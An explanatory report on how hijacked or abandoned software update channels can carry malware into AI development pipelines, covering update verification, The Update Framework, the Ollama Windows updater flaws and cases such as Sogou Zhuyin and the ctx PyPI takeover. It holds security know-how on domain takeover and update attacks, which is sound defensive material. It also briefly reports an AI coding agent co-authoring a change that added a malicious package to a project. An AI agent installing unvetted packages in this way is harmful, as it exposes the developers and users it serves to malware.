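# Hijacked software update channels and abandoned update servers as a route for malware into AI development

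## How software updates work and where AI development relies on them

A software update replaces an installed program, or part of one, with a newer version. Publishers issue updates to repair security holes and add features, and most desktop software now fetches them automatically. The update channel is the whole path by which new versions reach users. It includes the publisher's account, the system that builds the software, the server, the network and the update program, which is the part of the installed application that requests, downloads and installs new versions.

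An update channel gives its operator standing permission to put new code on other people's machines. An attacker who controls one part of the channel can use that permission too, and then only the checks inside the update program can stop them. AI development relies on many of these channels. Some are the ordinary updaters of code editors and desktop tools. Others do the same job but aren't called updaters, such as a line in a training script that downloads the current version of a model each time the script runs.

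### One update, step by step

Firefox's update process, which Mozilla's *Update Implementation* describes in full, is fairly typical. A timer inside the browser starts a check. The browser looks up the update server's domain name in the domain name system (DNS), the internet's directory, which returns a numeric address. The server at that address sends back a manifest, a small file that gives the newest version and its download location. Firefox downloads that version in the background, marks it as pending and waits for a restart. If a newer version comes out in the meantime, Firefox downloads it and replaces the pending one. At the next start, the browser launches a separate program, the update binary, and exits. The update binary replaces the browser's files and starts the browser again, and the checks resume.

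Sparkle's *Publishing an update*, the manual for an updater that many Mac applications use, gives an example manifest of about a dozen lines. It contains a title, a version number, a link to the release notes, a date, and the download address with the file's length and signature. A publisher can also mark an update as critical in the manifest, which prevents users from skipping it. The developer normally writes the manifest's own address into the application before shipping it.

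The update program should check what it has downloaded before running any of it. A hash, which is a short fingerprint of a file, shows whether the file matches the fingerprint but not who made either, so an attacker who writes the manifest can supply a matching hash. A code signature is a mark that the publisher makes with a secret key and the update program checks with a public key it already holds. Under Sparkle's instructions, developers must sign their updates to guard against corruption and tampering with the connection. Some update programs don't check signatures, or check them poorly.

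Installing an update often requires more rights over the machine than the program itself has. On Windows, Mozilla uses a small background service so that users don't have to approve each Firefox update. An ordinary process can start this service, which runs with higher rights. The service therefore first verifies that the updater carries Mozilla's signature, using certificate details that the installer stored in a protected part of the system. Malware that gets through an updater of this kind starts with the same high rights, and the user sees no prompt.

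### How a name becomes abandoned

An installed copy keeps sending requests to its stored update address even if the publisher has gone out of business. If the publisher stops paying for a domain, deletes a storage folder or gives up an account, the address may pass to someone else while the requests continue.

Domain names are in effect rented. According to *Renewing Your Domain Name*, a guide from ICANN, which coordinates the domain name system, the registrar (the company that sold the name) may allow renewal for up to 45 days after expiry. The old owner then has 30 days to restore the name before any third party can register it. *What Happens When a Domain Expires?*, a help page from the registrar DNSimple, adds a five-day wait before the name goes back on sale. Together these stages last at most 80 days, and domains under country codes can skip some or all of them. Thottungal Valapu, Jonker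 and colleagues (2026), in *Zombies in Alternate Realities*, describe "dropcatching", or registering a lapsed domain the moment it is deleted, as common. They also point out that other systems that rely on a domain cannot subscribe to notices of a change in ownership.

Cloud storage has a similar gap. Developers often host downloads in a storage bucket, a named container in Amazon's cloud. According to AWS's *Namespaces for general purpose buckets*, bucket names are unique across accounts by default, and a deleted bucket's name returns to the shared pool. Another customer can then create a bucket with the same name and may receive requests meant for the deleted one. Amazon now also offers names that no other account can ever reuse, but publishers have to opt in.

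Many open-source projects keep their code on GitHub, where anyone can claim a username once its owner changes it. GitHub's *Username changes* explains that the site redirects requests for a repository (a project folder) from its old address to its new one until the new holder of the old username creates a repository with the same name, which overrides the redirect. GitHub's *Username reference* lists exceptions. For instance, the site permanently retires the old combination of owner and repository name if users made more than 100 copies of the repository in the week before the change. A repository that a few old programs fetch once a month falls well below that threshold.

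An abandoned name is a domain, bucket or account name that its owner has given up but software still refers to. An abandoned update server is one that programs reach through such a name. Attackers can register the name, but so can defenders, who can turn it into a sinkhole by recording or dropping the incoming requests so that no attacker can answer them.

Installed copies of an application keep checking the old update address because publishers usually change it through an update, which the copies have to get from that same address. A publisher who moves to a new manifest address can put it into the next version of the application, as Sparkle suggests for major changes. A copy that misses that version keeps the old address for as long as it is installed.

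### Four points of attack

An attacker can take over an abandoned domain without a break-in by registering it, putting a server behind it and waiting for requests, as attackers did with the lapsed update domain of Sogou Zhuyin, a discontinued program for typing Chinese. An abandoned domain can also give an attacker access to an account that is still in use. Vanderlee and Carrera (2026), in *Batten Down Your Packages*, guidance from Google's threat-intelligence group, warn of this risk at package registries, the public stores from which developers' tools install software components (PyPI for Python, npm for JavaScript). If a package maintainer's email address belongs to an expired domain, whoever buys the domain can receive the password-reset message and publish under the maintainer's name.

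An attacker can also redirect traffic between the user and the update server without taking over the server or its domain name. In DNS cache poisoning, for example, the attacker plants a false answer in a lookup server, so the update program connects to the wrong machine. An encrypted connection makes this harder because the machine at the other end must present a certificate for the domain. But a certificate can remain valid after the domain changes hands, and Thottungal Valapu and colleagues describe how a former owner who still holds one could combine it with cache poisoning to impersonate the genuine site.

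Breaking into the update server, or into the company that hosts it, gives an attacker control of the real update address. From June to December 2025, for example, intruders compromised the hosting infrastructure that served updates for Notepad++, a text editor popular with programmers. Vanderlee and Carrera report affected organisations in South Korea and France.

The remaining point of attack is the publisher's own account or build pipeline, the automated system that tests, builds and publishes software (often called CI/CD). In March 2026, attackers whom Google links to North Korea tricked the maintainer of axios, a JavaScript component with over 100 million downloads a week, took over his account and released malicious versions. npm removed them within three hours. A compromised build pipeline is worse in that the legitimate system itself produces the malicious file, so the signature is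 valid (Cesarano and Monperrus, 2026, *The Grand Software Supply Chain of AI Systems*). The provenance record, a signed statement of which source code and build pipeline produced the file, can also be valid.

Redirecting traffic, breaking into a server and compromising a publisher are all live-channel hijacks, meaning attacks on an update channel that its owner still runs. Vanderlee and Carrera judge with high confidence that tampering with a vendor's source code or update mechanism "remains rare" and is mostly used for espionage against chosen targets, whereas attacks through open-source packages have grown sharply. The difference may partly be one of visibility, because they also report that malicious packages are noisy and are discovered much faster than this older kind of tampering.

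### Update channels in an AI development pipeline

An AI development pipeline consists of the steps for collecting data and for training, evaluating and releasing AI models, along with the machines and tools that carry them out. To see how much outside software such a pipeline uses, Cesarano and Monperrus assembled a reference stack of 48 open-source projects in documented production use. The projects declare 4,664 direct dependencies. Including indirect dependencies, the total is 11,508 packages and about 392 million lines of code. Even a team that uses only some of these projects depends on thousands of packages, each with somebody who can publish a new version.

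On a developer's own machine, the most familiar update channel is the code editor's. Visual Studio Code has a new release every week. By default, it checks for updates in the background and downloads them from two fixed addresses, according to Microsoft's *Manage updates in enterprise environments*. An administrator can turn this updater off, but that does not cover extensions, which are add-ons written by many different publishers and delivered through a separate channel. Since June 2026, the editor has waited two hours before automatically installing a newly published extension version (GitHub, 2026), though SC Media reports that extensions from Microsoft, GitHub and OpenAI are exempt. Desktop tools such as terminals, database viewers and file-transfer programs often have their own updaters too, as does Notepad++.

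Most of the code in a training run comes from package registries. Developers can pin a package to one exact version or file hash so that their tools do not automatically take a newer one. Otherwise, a fresh installation generally takes the newest version that the project's requirements allow. Installing a package can itself run code. *An Empirical Study of Observability Limits in Advanced Software Supply Chain Attacks* (Tan, Guo and colleagues, 2026) examined a public collection of malicious packages and found that 15,583 of the 16,223 with a labelled trigger, or 96%, act at installation. npm stopped running install scripts by default in July 2026. Early in 2026, a backdoored release of LiteLLM, a library for calling many AI models, also reached developers through a package registry.

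Training jobs usually run inside a container image, a bundle of a program and the libraries it needs. Many teams start from a ready-made base image in NVIDIA's registry. When NVIDIA patches the base image, the change carries over to every training job and deployed system that inherits from it, as Cesarano and Monperrus note, and no single manifest lists everything in the finished image. The drivers for the graphics processors (GPUs) that do the training sit beneath the container and have deep access to the machine. Even a legitimate driver update can change how training converges and what the finished model outputs.

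Models and data also have distribution channels. A model hub is a public store of trained models and datasets, and training scripts fetch models from it by name. The best-known hub is Hugging Face. Some large datasets contain only web addresses, not the pictures or documents themselves. LAION-5B, for example, covers about five billion images, which each user downloads from wherever the addresses now lead, so whoever now holds a domain on the list controls what users download from it. The content can change without a new version number. Cesarano and Monperrus make this point about outside data sources generally, and add that the change enters the dataset unnoticed unless somebody recorded the state of the source at collection.

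All of this also applies to coding agents, AI systems that write and run code on a developer's behalf, because they can choose and install software themselves. Vanderlee and Carrera relay a report that North Korean attackers uploaded malicious cryptocurrency-themed packages, and that an AI coding agent then co-authored a change adding one of them to a legitimate trading project. An agent may not hesitate over an unfamiliar package name as a person might.

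### A model loaded by name

How "the latest version" turns into an automatic update is easiest to see in a single line of code. Hugging Face's *Loading models* gives this example, slightly shortened here:

`from_pretrained("sgugger/custom-resnet50d", trust_remote_code=True)`

The text before the slash is the name of an account on the hub, and the text after it is the name of a model. The second setting lets the library run code that the account's owner has stored with the model. Because the line doesn't specify a version, the library downloads the latest one from the repository's main branch, according to Hugging Face's *Download files from the Hub*.

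Suppose a researcher writes this line in January, and in March the owner of the account replaces the model's code. The next time the researcher's script contacts the hub, it downloads the March files and runs the March code, even though the researcher hasn't changed or approved anything. The script in effect has an update program, with the hub as its update server. If someone else controls the account by March, the script runs that person's code instead.

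Hugging Face advises users to name a revision by its commit hash, which identifies one exact state of the repository. A version label is less safe because an attacker with access to the repository can put different files behind the same label. For this reason, *B615*, a rule in the Python security scanner Bandit, flags downloads that name the main branch or a label like "v1.0.0". Leaving out the second setting also helps. If the model is then loaded from the safetensors format, which holds weights and no program code, a new version can change how the model behaves but should not run anything on the machine.

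Few projects pin their models to a specific version. *Software Dependencies 2.0* (2025) examined 401 open-source applications that reuse trained models, all with at least 100 stars (bookmarks from users) on GitHub, and found that 47 (12%) specified a model version. That count includes projects that used version labels, so the share with a fixed model may be lower. In 236 of the projects, the model's name appeared only in the source code, where a security team that reads only configuration files would miss it. The code dates from February 2024, and habits may have improved since.

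Models that stay on a provider's servers raise a milder form of the problem, since no new file reaches the user's machine when they change. *LLM Code Smells* (2026), a catalogue of common mistakes in programs that use language models, warns that if a program requests a model by a moving name such as "gpt-4o" instead of a dated snapshot, the model's behaviour can change with no change to the user's code. Evaluation results from before and after the change then describe different models.

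### What an intruder could want

Recent attacks on open-source packages have mainly aimed to steal credentials. Between February and May 2026, a group known as TeamPCP used compromised packages to plant programs that steal passwords and access keys, and it sold what it stole or shared it with extortion gangs. Vanderlee and Carrera also saw the group try to move from compromised AI software into the victims' wider networks. Build pipelines are an especially rich source of credentials. Those that Cesarano and Monperrus describe hold credentials for package registries, model stores, container registries and production machines, so an attacker who steals them from one pipeline may be able to publish through several other update channels.

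*Securing the AI Agent* (2026) surveys the software around deployed models and identifies similar targets. Experiment trackers, which record the settings and results of training runs, hold data and credentials. A model server without a password lets an attacker use expensive GPU time, copy the model or poison it. Those risks come from services left open to the internet, but malware that arrives in an update could reach the same targets from inside. Model weights, the numbers that training produces, are an obvious target when a company keeps them private, because stealing them saves the cost of training. Private training data may be worth stealing for the same reason.

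An intruder could also alter a model in place. Reproducible builds defend ordinary software against such tampering by letting an independent party compile the same source code and compare hashes. But two honest training runs produce different weights, because GPU scheduling and rounding errors vary from run to run. Cesarano and Monperrus describe a hypothetical attacker who compromises a training cluster and produces a backdoored model. The model's records would all be valid, and a second run on clean machines would give a different hash whether or not anyone had interfered.

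## What an update program must check

An attacker who controls an update address supplies both the manifest and the file. The update program therefore has to base its decision to install on something it had before it sent its request. Two common checks, an encrypted connection and a hash, usually don't provide that.

### Encrypted connections and hashes

Certificate authorities issue the certificates used for encrypted (HTTPS) connections to anyone who can show control of a domain, for instance by placing a particular file on the website. They do not check who owned the domain before or whose software still contacts it. Someone who registers a lapsed update domain can therefore get a valid certificate for it, often free and within minutes. The update program will accept that certificate and download malware over an encrypted connection.

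*A Look In the Mirror* (Cappos, Samuel and colleagues, 2008) examines ten package managers, the programs that install and update software on Linux and similar systems. Package managers often download from mirrors, where outside organisations host copies of the main server. A draft of the paper explains that HTTPS protects against someone who intercepts the traffic but not against a malicious mirror, "because the client is communicating with the computer it intends to". For the same reason, HTTPS doesn't protect against a malicious new owner of an abandoned domain.

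An encrypted connection can fail to protect updates even while the publisher still owns the domain. *Survivable Key Compromise in Software Update Systems* (Samuel, Mathewson and colleagues, 2010) points out that a web server has to keep its secret key in memory on an internet-facing machine. An intruder on that machine can answer update requests without stealing the key. Certificate authorities also make mistakes. VeriSign once issued a certificate in Microsoft's name to an attacker who claimed to work there. At the time of the paper, Firefox on Mac and Linux and Google's update program for the Mac relied on the encrypted connection alone.

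A hash from the same server as the file detects little beyond damaged downloads, because an attacker who controls the server can replace both. A hash is more useful if it reaches the user by another route. If a developer pinned a package's hash in January, someone who takes over the server in March can't change the developer's copy of the hash. A publisher can also sign a list of hashes. Samuel and colleagues describe this as common practice, because one signature on a small file then covers every other file on the server.

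### The rule for accepting an update

A code signature doesn't depend on the server, and buying the domain does not give the buyer the publisher's secret key. But the signature only shows that the publisher signed something at some time. Old versions with known security holes carry valid signatures too. The program therefore also has to check the version and the date. Let *m* be the manifest, *s* its signature and *K* the public key that the program already holds. The manifest lists the new version *v*, the file's hash *h* and an expiry date *e*, and the installed version is *v*₀. The program should install a file *f* only if

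Verify(*K*, *m*, *s*) = true, and hash(*f*) = *h*, and *v* > *v*₀, and today's date < *e*.

The first condition rules out a forged manifest, and the second rules out any file other than the one the publisher listed. The third prevents a rollback attack, in which the attacker sends an old, correctly signed version to exploit its security holes.

The expiry date protects against freeze attacks, in which an attacker keeps sending the manifest that the program saw last time, so the program concludes that it is up to date. In *Attacks on Package Managers*, Cappos, Samuel and colleagues describe how a malicious mirror can keep a machine on an insecure version of OpenSSL, a widely used encryption library, by sending an old file list whose signature is still valid. Nothing gets installed, so the first three conditions never apply. With an expiry date, the program eventually rejects the old list,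 and the attacker has no key to sign a later date. This requires a correct clock, and Samuel and colleagues warn that an attacker who can change the machine's clock may be able to continue the freeze.

In 2008 none of the ten package managers met the whole rule. Cappos and colleagues found that all ten were open to freeze attacks and that three checked no signatures. Most would not replace an installed package with an older one, so a rollback worked against them only on a first install. This could matter for machine learning, where build systems often set up a fresh environment for each job and so have no installed version to compare with.

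### Five sets of checks against four attacks

Suppose a text editor, now at version 4.1, checks its publisher's server for a newer version, and an attacker wants to send malware in reply. The table gives the result for each of the four points of attack. Each row describes the only protection in place, and the fourth row assumes one signing key and no check of version or date.

| What the update program checks | Abandoned address | Redirected traffic | Update server broken into | Publisher's account or build pipeline compromised |
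| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Nothing | Malware installed | Malware installed | Malware installed | Malware installed |
| Encrypted connection only | Malware installed | Blocked, unless the attacker has a certificate for the domain | Malware installed | Malware installed |
| Hash in the manifest | Malware installed | Malware installed | Malware installed, unless the manifest is on another server | Malware installed |
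| Signature from one key | Malware blocked; rollback and freeze possible | Malware blocked; rollback and freeze possible | Malware blocked if the key is elsewhere; rollback and freeze possible | Malware installed if the attacker can get it signed |
| Signed metadata with expiry dates and several keys | Malware and rollback blocked; freeze detected at expiry | Malware and rollback blocked; freeze detected at expiry | Malware and rollback blocked; freeze detected at expiry | Blocked if the attacker controls too few keys; otherwise malware installed |

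Encryption offers significant protection only against redirected traffic. Even that protection fails if a certificate authority is mistaken or malicious, or if the attacker used to own the domain and still has a valid certificate for it.

The exception in the hash row applies when a publisher keeps the manifest on its own server and leaves the large download to a mirror. An intruder on the mirror can then swap the file but not the hash, though an intruder on the publisher's server can change both.

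A signature protects against a break-in at the server only if the signing key is kept somewhere else. In August 2008, intruders compromised the server that the Linux distribution Fedora used to sign its packages. The server held the signing key, and staff typed the key's passphrase there whenever they signed a package. Fedora then sent out a replacement key in a package signed with the old key, which the intruders might have had.

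Red Hat had a similar break-in at about the same time. The attacker got several malicious versions of OpenSSH, a remote-login program, signed with Red Hat's genuine key. Red Hat believed the key never left its special hardware, but this did not protect users, because a signature obtained by misusing the key still verifies. Samuel and colleagues therefore treat the ability to get files signed as equivalent to stealing the key.

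Requiring several keys reduces that risk, but it doesn't help if a compromised build pipeline produces the malicious file and the maintainers all sign it in good faith. Samuel and colleagues' design doesn't cover this case because they assume that a project's internal handling of its code is secure.

### The Update Framework

The bottom row of the table corresponds to The Update Framework (TUF), an open-source design that grew out of the 2008 study and an update program for the Tor anonymity network. Cappos and colleagues had shown that attackers hardly needed to break in anywhere, by using false credentials to obtain an official mirror from each of the five Linux distributions they tried. According to the draft of *A Look In the Mirror*, they invented a company and an administrator and rented a server for $200 a month. They attacked nobody, but they estimated from the requests their mirrors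 received that a malicious mirror could compromise or crash hundreds to thousands of machines a week. The attacker they imagined can answer requests and has old signed files but no signing key. Somebody who has just registered an abandoned name is in the same position.

TUF assumes that attackers will sooner or later steal a key. It therefore divides the signing among four roles, each with its own keys and its own metadata file. (The 2010 paper called the snapshot role "release".)

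| Role | What its file contains | What a thief can do with this role's keys alone |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Root | The trusted keys for every role | Everything, including installing malware |
| Targets | Hash and length of each file on offer | Nothing immediately |
| Snapshot | The current version of every other metadata file except the timestamp | Nothing immediately |
| Timestamp | Hash of the latest snapshot file, with a short expiry date | A freeze, until other metadata expires |

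In the example, the editor first downloads the timestamp file, which is small and may be the only file it needs. If the timestamp file lists a new snapshot, the editor downloads that to find out which other metadata has changed. If the root file has changed, the editor installs the new keys and starts again. Otherwise it reads the targets file, downloads version 4.2 and compares the hash. It stops downloading at the expected length, so a hostile server can't fill the disk with an endless download. At each step, the editor checks the signatures and the expiry date and refuses metadata older than what it has already seen.

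The snapshot protects against a mix-and-match attack, in which the attacker combines files that were never on the server together. For example, a new application might arrive with an old, vulnerable version of a library it depends on. Both files would have genuine signatures, so checking signatures alone would not catch the attack. This matters little for a text editor that comes as a single file, but it matters more for a package registry, which offers thousands of separately updated components.

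The separate roles also limit what an attacker can do with stolen keys. An attacker with the targets keys can sign a list that includes malware, but the editor accepts only the targets file named in the current snapshot, and only the snapshot named in the current timestamp. The attacker therefore needs the keys for all three roles. In practice, the timestamp key has to be on a connected machine because a program signs with it constantly, and many projects automate snapshot signing too. Samuel and colleagues concede that needing these two keys may not hinder an attacker much. Most of the protection then comes from the root and targets keys, which people can keep offline.

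For those two roles they recommend a threshold, so a file needs valid signatures from at least *t* of *n* keys. Suppose three maintainers, Ana, Ben and Chloe, hold one key each and the threshold is two. A thief who takes only Ana's key can't sign anything the editor will accept. Ben and Chloe can then sign a new root file that omits her key, and editors that receive it stop trusting that key. If Chloe loses her key, Ana and Ben can still publish. With a two-of-two threshold, which Samuel and colleagues allow for small projects, a thief would have a harder time getting enough keys, but losing either key would stop all updates.

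If thefts are independent and a thief obtains each key with probability *p*, the thief obtains at least two of the three with probability 3*p*²(1 − *p*) + *p*³. For *p* = 5%, this is about 0.7%, a seventh of the risk with a single key. Most of this reduction depends on the thefts being independent. Three keys on one laptop have roughly the security of one key, and Samuel and colleagues advise separate machines and different passwords. They also say that nobody can really measure the probability of a theft, so the 5% is only an illustration.

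The framework was meant for registries as well as single programs. In 2010, the tool that installed libraries from PyPI had no security for finding or installing updates. In a prototype, Samuel and colleagues gave each of more than 8,000 libraries its own role, so that a developer's key could sign only that developer's libraries. The snapshot file grew to 1.5 MB, or 460 KB compressed, which was close to the 446 KB that the existing tool already downloaded on each run.

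An update program can implement the rules incorrectly. According to Vulners, a database of software flaws, the client library go-tuf did not properly check for rollbacks in roles other than root, so an attacker could make it accept older software than it had already received. The root keys must also reach the user safely. The Update Framework's specification requires them to come with the client and offers no protection for a program downloaded manually from the wrong site.

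### When the publisher is gone

Registering a lapsed domain doesn't give the new owner the publisher's signing keys, so the risk depends heavily on what the publisher did with them. If the publisher destroyed the keys, nobody can sign another update. If it sold the product, the buyer may have received both the domain and the keys, and could then publish updates that pass every check, with fresh expiry dates. Keys may also remain on an old build server or a former employee's laptop. A thief then has years to find them, and no maintainer is left to notice the theft or sign a root file that revokes the keys.

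Expiry works well when nobody has the signing keys. The Update Framework's *Security* says that trust should expire if it is not renewed. An example configuration in Red Hat's *Chapter 3. Updating The Update Framework metadata files* sets the timestamp to expire after 10 days and the other files after 26 weeks. If a publisher with those settings signs everything for the last time on 1 June and then closes, its timestamp expires on 11 June. After that, a new owner of the domain can't send anything the update program will accept. A new owner who also found the timestamp key could keep users frozen on the last release until the other files expire at the end of November, but still couldn't install malware.

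The framework only detects the problem, though. Its specification leaves the response to the update program, and implementations differ. The client code in Fuchsia, an operating system from Google, checks the signatures on a timestamp and returns an error if it has expired. A client library documented on Docs.rs has an "Unsafe" setting that accepts expired metadata, with a warning that this removes a protection against replayed files. For abandoned software, a safe response would be to refuse the file, keep the installed version and tell the user that updates have stopped. The old version would still have its security holes, but the user could decide to remove it. If the program silently retried every day instead, the user wouldn't know that anything was wrong.

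Ignoring expiry dates can be tempting because active publishers miss them too. HashiCorp's *Windows Binaries Affected by Expired Signing Certificate* (2026) describes a problem that lasted from 14 to 22 January and ended only when the company's engineers produced new, usable Windows versions of its software. The expired date was on a code-signing certificate, not TUF metadata, but a publisher with an automatic expiry rule takes on the same kind of deadline.

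Strict checking has another drawback once a publisher is gone, because it also blocks outsiders who want to help. The updater of Time4Popcorn, a film-streaming program, could install unverified code with elevated rights. The Hacker News' *Researchers Push Over 2 Million Updates to Remotely Disable Popcorn Time Updater* (2026) reports that the security company Eye Security sent out more than 2 million updates in October 2026 that disabled the updater. If the updater had required the original publisher's signature, no outsider without the key could have disabled it this way, but it would also have been far less dangerous to leave running.

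### The missing check in Ollama for Windows

Ollama is an open-source tool for running language models on your own computer. Bartłomiej Dmitruk of the security company Striga audited its code and found two flaws in its update program for Windows. CERT Polska (2026), Poland's computer emergency team, published the flaws on 29 April.

The first flaw in Ollama's auto-updater is that the function meant to verify each download's signature reports success without checking the file. The Mac version checks signatures properly, according to Help Net Security's *Unpatched flaws turn Ollama’s auto-updater into a persistent RCE vector, researchers say*, so the developers evidently knew the check was needed.

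The second flaw is that the update program chooses where to save the file partly from text in the server's reply, and doesn't check that text. A hostile server can therefore put malware in the Windows Startup folder, whose programs run at every login. The update program would delete a file that failed verification, but no file ever fails, so the malware stays and runs without a warning. Signing the file isn't enough if the program also acts on unsigned parts of the reply.

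An attacker has to control the reply that Ollama receives. Dmitruk named three ways to do so: breaking into the update servers, changing settings on a machine the attacker already has access to, or intercepting the connection with a forged certificate. Ollama for Windows is therefore in the table's second row, where the encrypted connection is the only barrier. That barrier does make an attack harder. CERT Polska scored the second flaw 7.7 out of 10 for severity and rated the attack as complex to carry out, according to NVD's *CVE-2026-42249 Detail*, a record in the US government's vulnerability database. Neither CERT Polska nor Help Net Security describes an actual attack through these flaws. But if an intruder did break into the update server, the affected copies would install whatever the server sent. Automatic updating is on by default and needs no click from the user.

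Striga wrote to Ollama's security address in late January 2026 and got no reply. One maintainer acknowledged a message sent to a personal address but then stopped replying, and after five weeks CERT Polska took over the disclosure. CERT Polska lists versions 0.12.10 to 0.17.5 as confirmed vulnerable. By comparing source code, Striga found the same faults in later releases up to 0.22.0, and Dmitruk told Help Net Security that 0.23.0 contained no fix either. The release notes for the next two versions don't mention the flaws, according to Borecraft, a small technical site. The American vulnerability record, last changed on 17 June, lists no patch.

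Dmitruk advises users to switch off automatic downloads in Ollama's settings, which stops the update program before it reads any reply from the server. Users then have to install new versions by hand, including those that fix unrelated security holes.

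## Abandoned update servers taken over by attackers

To exploit the flaws in Ollama's update program, an attacker would have to control the reply from a server that Ollama still runs. The attackers in the Sogou Zhuyin case had an easier task because the publisher had let the domain name of its update server lapse. They registered the domain, and the update program then downloaded malware from them. This is the best-documented case of attackers taking over and using an abandoned update server.

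In several other cases, the expired domain had handled a publisher's email, and the attackers used it to get into the publisher's account on a working software store or package registry. A code signature could have stopped the Sogou Zhuyin attack, but it offers much less protection when the malware comes from the publisher's real account.

### Sogou Zhuyin

Sogou Zhuyin is an input method editor, a program that turns keystrokes into Chinese characters. The Chinese technology company Sogou made it for users in Taiwan, where Zhuyin is the main system for writing Mandarin by sound. Sogou discontinued it in June 2019, but the program's updater still contained an address under sogouzhuyin.com. Attackers took over that domain in October 2024 and began sending malicious updates in November, according to *TAOTH Campaign Exploits End-of-Support Software to Target Traditional Chinese Users and Dissidents*,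 which the security company Trend Micro published in August 2025. *Thumbing through the DNS Trail of the TAOTH Campaign*, a CircleID article by a seller of domain data, dates the domain's new registration to 17 October.

By 2025 the attackers were also offering the program's installer on the domain. In March somebody added the download address to the program's page on the Traditional Chinese Wikipedia. Trend Micro found that the download was Sogou's own unmodified installer, so a virus scan of it would have found none of the attackers' malware.

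The malware arrived a few hours after installation, when the program's updater, ZhuyinUp.exe, started automatically and requested a manifest from the fixed address. The manifest contained a download address and an MD5 hash. The updater downloaded the file, confirmed that it matched the hash and ran it. The check gave no protection because the attackers had also written the manifest.

CyCraft's *TAOTH Analysis*, a later study that relies heavily on Trend Micro's findings, adds that the updater didn't check for a code signature. It also didn't require a particular certificate from the server, so it accepted any valid certificate for the domain.

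Trend Micro found at least several hundred victims, most in Taiwan and others in Taiwanese communities abroad. Some may have installed the program years earlier, since the malicious updates began about four months before the Wikipedia edit. Trend Micro describes in detail only infections through new installations, but an old copy with the same updater would have contacted the same address.

### How the attackers sorted their victims

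The updates delivered four families of malware. TOSHIS, in use since December 2024, runs only on machines whose language is set to Japanese, Taiwanese Chinese or mainland Chinese. It downloads another program that gives the attackers remote control. C6DOOR is a backdoor that can run commands, take screenshots, copy files and scan the local network. DESFY and GTELAM, which both appeared in May 2025, collect only file names. DESFY lists files on the desktop and in the Program Files folder. GTELAM lists Word, Excel and PowerPoint documents and sends the encrypted list to Google Drive, so the upload blends in with ordinary traffic.

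Trend Micro concludes that the attackers used these lists to find valuable victims. It saw no further activity on most machines, but on one the attackers looked around and then set up a remote connection with Visual Studio Code, the code editor. They downloaded Microsoft's command-line version from the official site, logged in through GitHub and installed the editor's tunnel feature as a permanent service. CyCraft recommends an alert for this feature on machines that don't belong to developers. That rule wouldn't protect an AI developer's computer, where a tunnel may be part of normal work.

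Trend Micro names researchers and technology executives among the campaign's targets, along with dissidents and journalists. The evidence comes largely from a related phishing operation, whose emails had documents that seemed chosen to interest these groups. Some emails led to fake file-sharing pages that delivered TOSHIS. Others led through a fake login page to Google's or Microsoft's real consent page, where the victim could unknowingly give the attackers access to a mailbox. Trend Micro linked the phishing to the campaign through TOSHIS, which it found on one of the phishing websites.

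The update server, by contrast, reached anyone who had the typing program. The attackers couldn't choose these people in advance, which would explain why they put so much effort into sorting them afterwards. A list of Program Files shows which development tools a person has installed, so the same method could pick out programmers. But neither Trend Micro nor CyCraft reports any attempt to do that, or any victim in an AI development pipeline.

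### Dell's backup domain and two content-delivery domains

For about a month in 2017, Dell lost control of a domain that its preinstalled backup program, Dell Backup and Recovery, contacted regularly. A contractor, SoftThinks, held the domain. Dell had discontinued the program in 2016, according to the company's statement in Security Affairs' *Krebs reported that Dell lost Control of dellbackupandrecoverycloudstorage Domain in June 2017*. The domain expired on 1 June 2017, but installed copies of the program kept contacting it. Domain Name Wire (2017) reports that the domain was sold through DropCatch, a service that registers expired names for its customers.

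The first public account, KrebsOnSecurity's *Dell Lost Control of Key Customer Support Domain for a Month* (2017), described signs that the domain may have been spreading malware. The new owner was linked to Team Internet, a company that appeared to trade in traffic from mistyped web addresses. According to Sophos (2017), the server behind the domain began appearing in malware alerts about two weeks after SoftThinks lost the domain. These alerts are weak evidence because such a server often hosts many domains, and the alerts may concern a different one. Domain Name Wire points out that even a flag on the domain itself doesn't prove that it served malware.

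Dell said it did not believe that the backup program's requests had led to any transfer of malware. Sophos accepts this, but it is a statement of belief from the company whose program was involved. Dell certainly lost the domain, but nobody has shown that the backup program received a malicious reply or would have installed one.

Content-delivery domains present a similar risk. A content delivery network stores copies of a website's files, including scripts, and sends them to visitors. The visitor's browser typically fetches and runs the current script when a page loads, so a new owner of the domain can replace the script without changing the website itself. The browser limits what the script can do to the machine, whereas an update program installs software with few or no limits.

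One such abandoned domain, netdna-ssl.com, had belonged to MaxCDN, a content delivery network that its last owner shut down in late 2023. Somebody registered the domain again on 24 July 2025. The web-security writer Scott Helme found nearly 4,000 files on GitHub that still mentioned one group of its old addresses. Cloudflare ranked the domain among the world's 20,000 most popular, so many browsers were evidently still looking it up.

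When Helme checked netdna-ssl.com, it wasn't serving malware. Its front page offered Instagram downloads and carried ads. Requests to the old script addresses failed because the new owner's certificate didn't cover them, though Helme says the owner could fix that with a single setting. The Hacker News' *An Abandoned CDN Domain Was Re-Registered. Thousands of Sites Still Call It* (September 2026) also reported no malware from the domain. The article describes a malware campaign, but it spread through hacked online shops.

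A different content-delivery domain did send people to malware, according to Infoblox, a company that sells DNS security. A startup's marketing service had used the domain until a larger company bought the startup and the domain expired. Major media websites kept the old addresses in their pages, and for years requests to them failed. In February 2026, a group that Infoblox calls Shady Squirrel registered the domain and began redirecting the sites' visitors to malware. Infoblox doesn't name the domain or the websites in this account, or say how many victims there were, so the account is hard for others to check.

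*What Gets Measured Gets Managed* (Ferdman and Nikiforakis, 2025) mentions another case, in which a program for stealing card details reached dozens of online shops through an expired domain.

### Accounts taken over through expired email domains

*Domain resurrection attacks come to Canonical's Snap Store* (Cimpanu, 2026) uses the term "domain resurrection attack" for the takeover of a publisher's account through an expired email domain. The attacker doesn't need to run an update server, because the store or registry distributes the malware as a normal new version. The encrypted connection is genuine, and the registry's hash matches the uploaded file.

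The evidence is strongest for ctx, a small Python package, because the administrators of PyPI had the account's activity logs. Their incident report, Python Security's *Account Takeover and Malicious Replacement of ctx Project*, shows that somebody registered the expired domain of the owner's email address at 18:40 on 14 May 2022 and reset the account's password twelve minutes later. The first malicious version was on PyPI by 19:19. The account did not use two-factor authentication. Before the attack, the package's only release was version 0.1.2, from 2014.

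The malicious versions collected the machine's environment variables, where developers often keep passwords and cloud access keys, and sent them to an outside server. On 21 May, the attacker deleted the original files and, about four minutes later, uploaded a malicious file labelled as another build of version 0.1.2. Under Python's naming rules, a project pinned to that version number could have installed this file unless it had also pinned the original file's hash.

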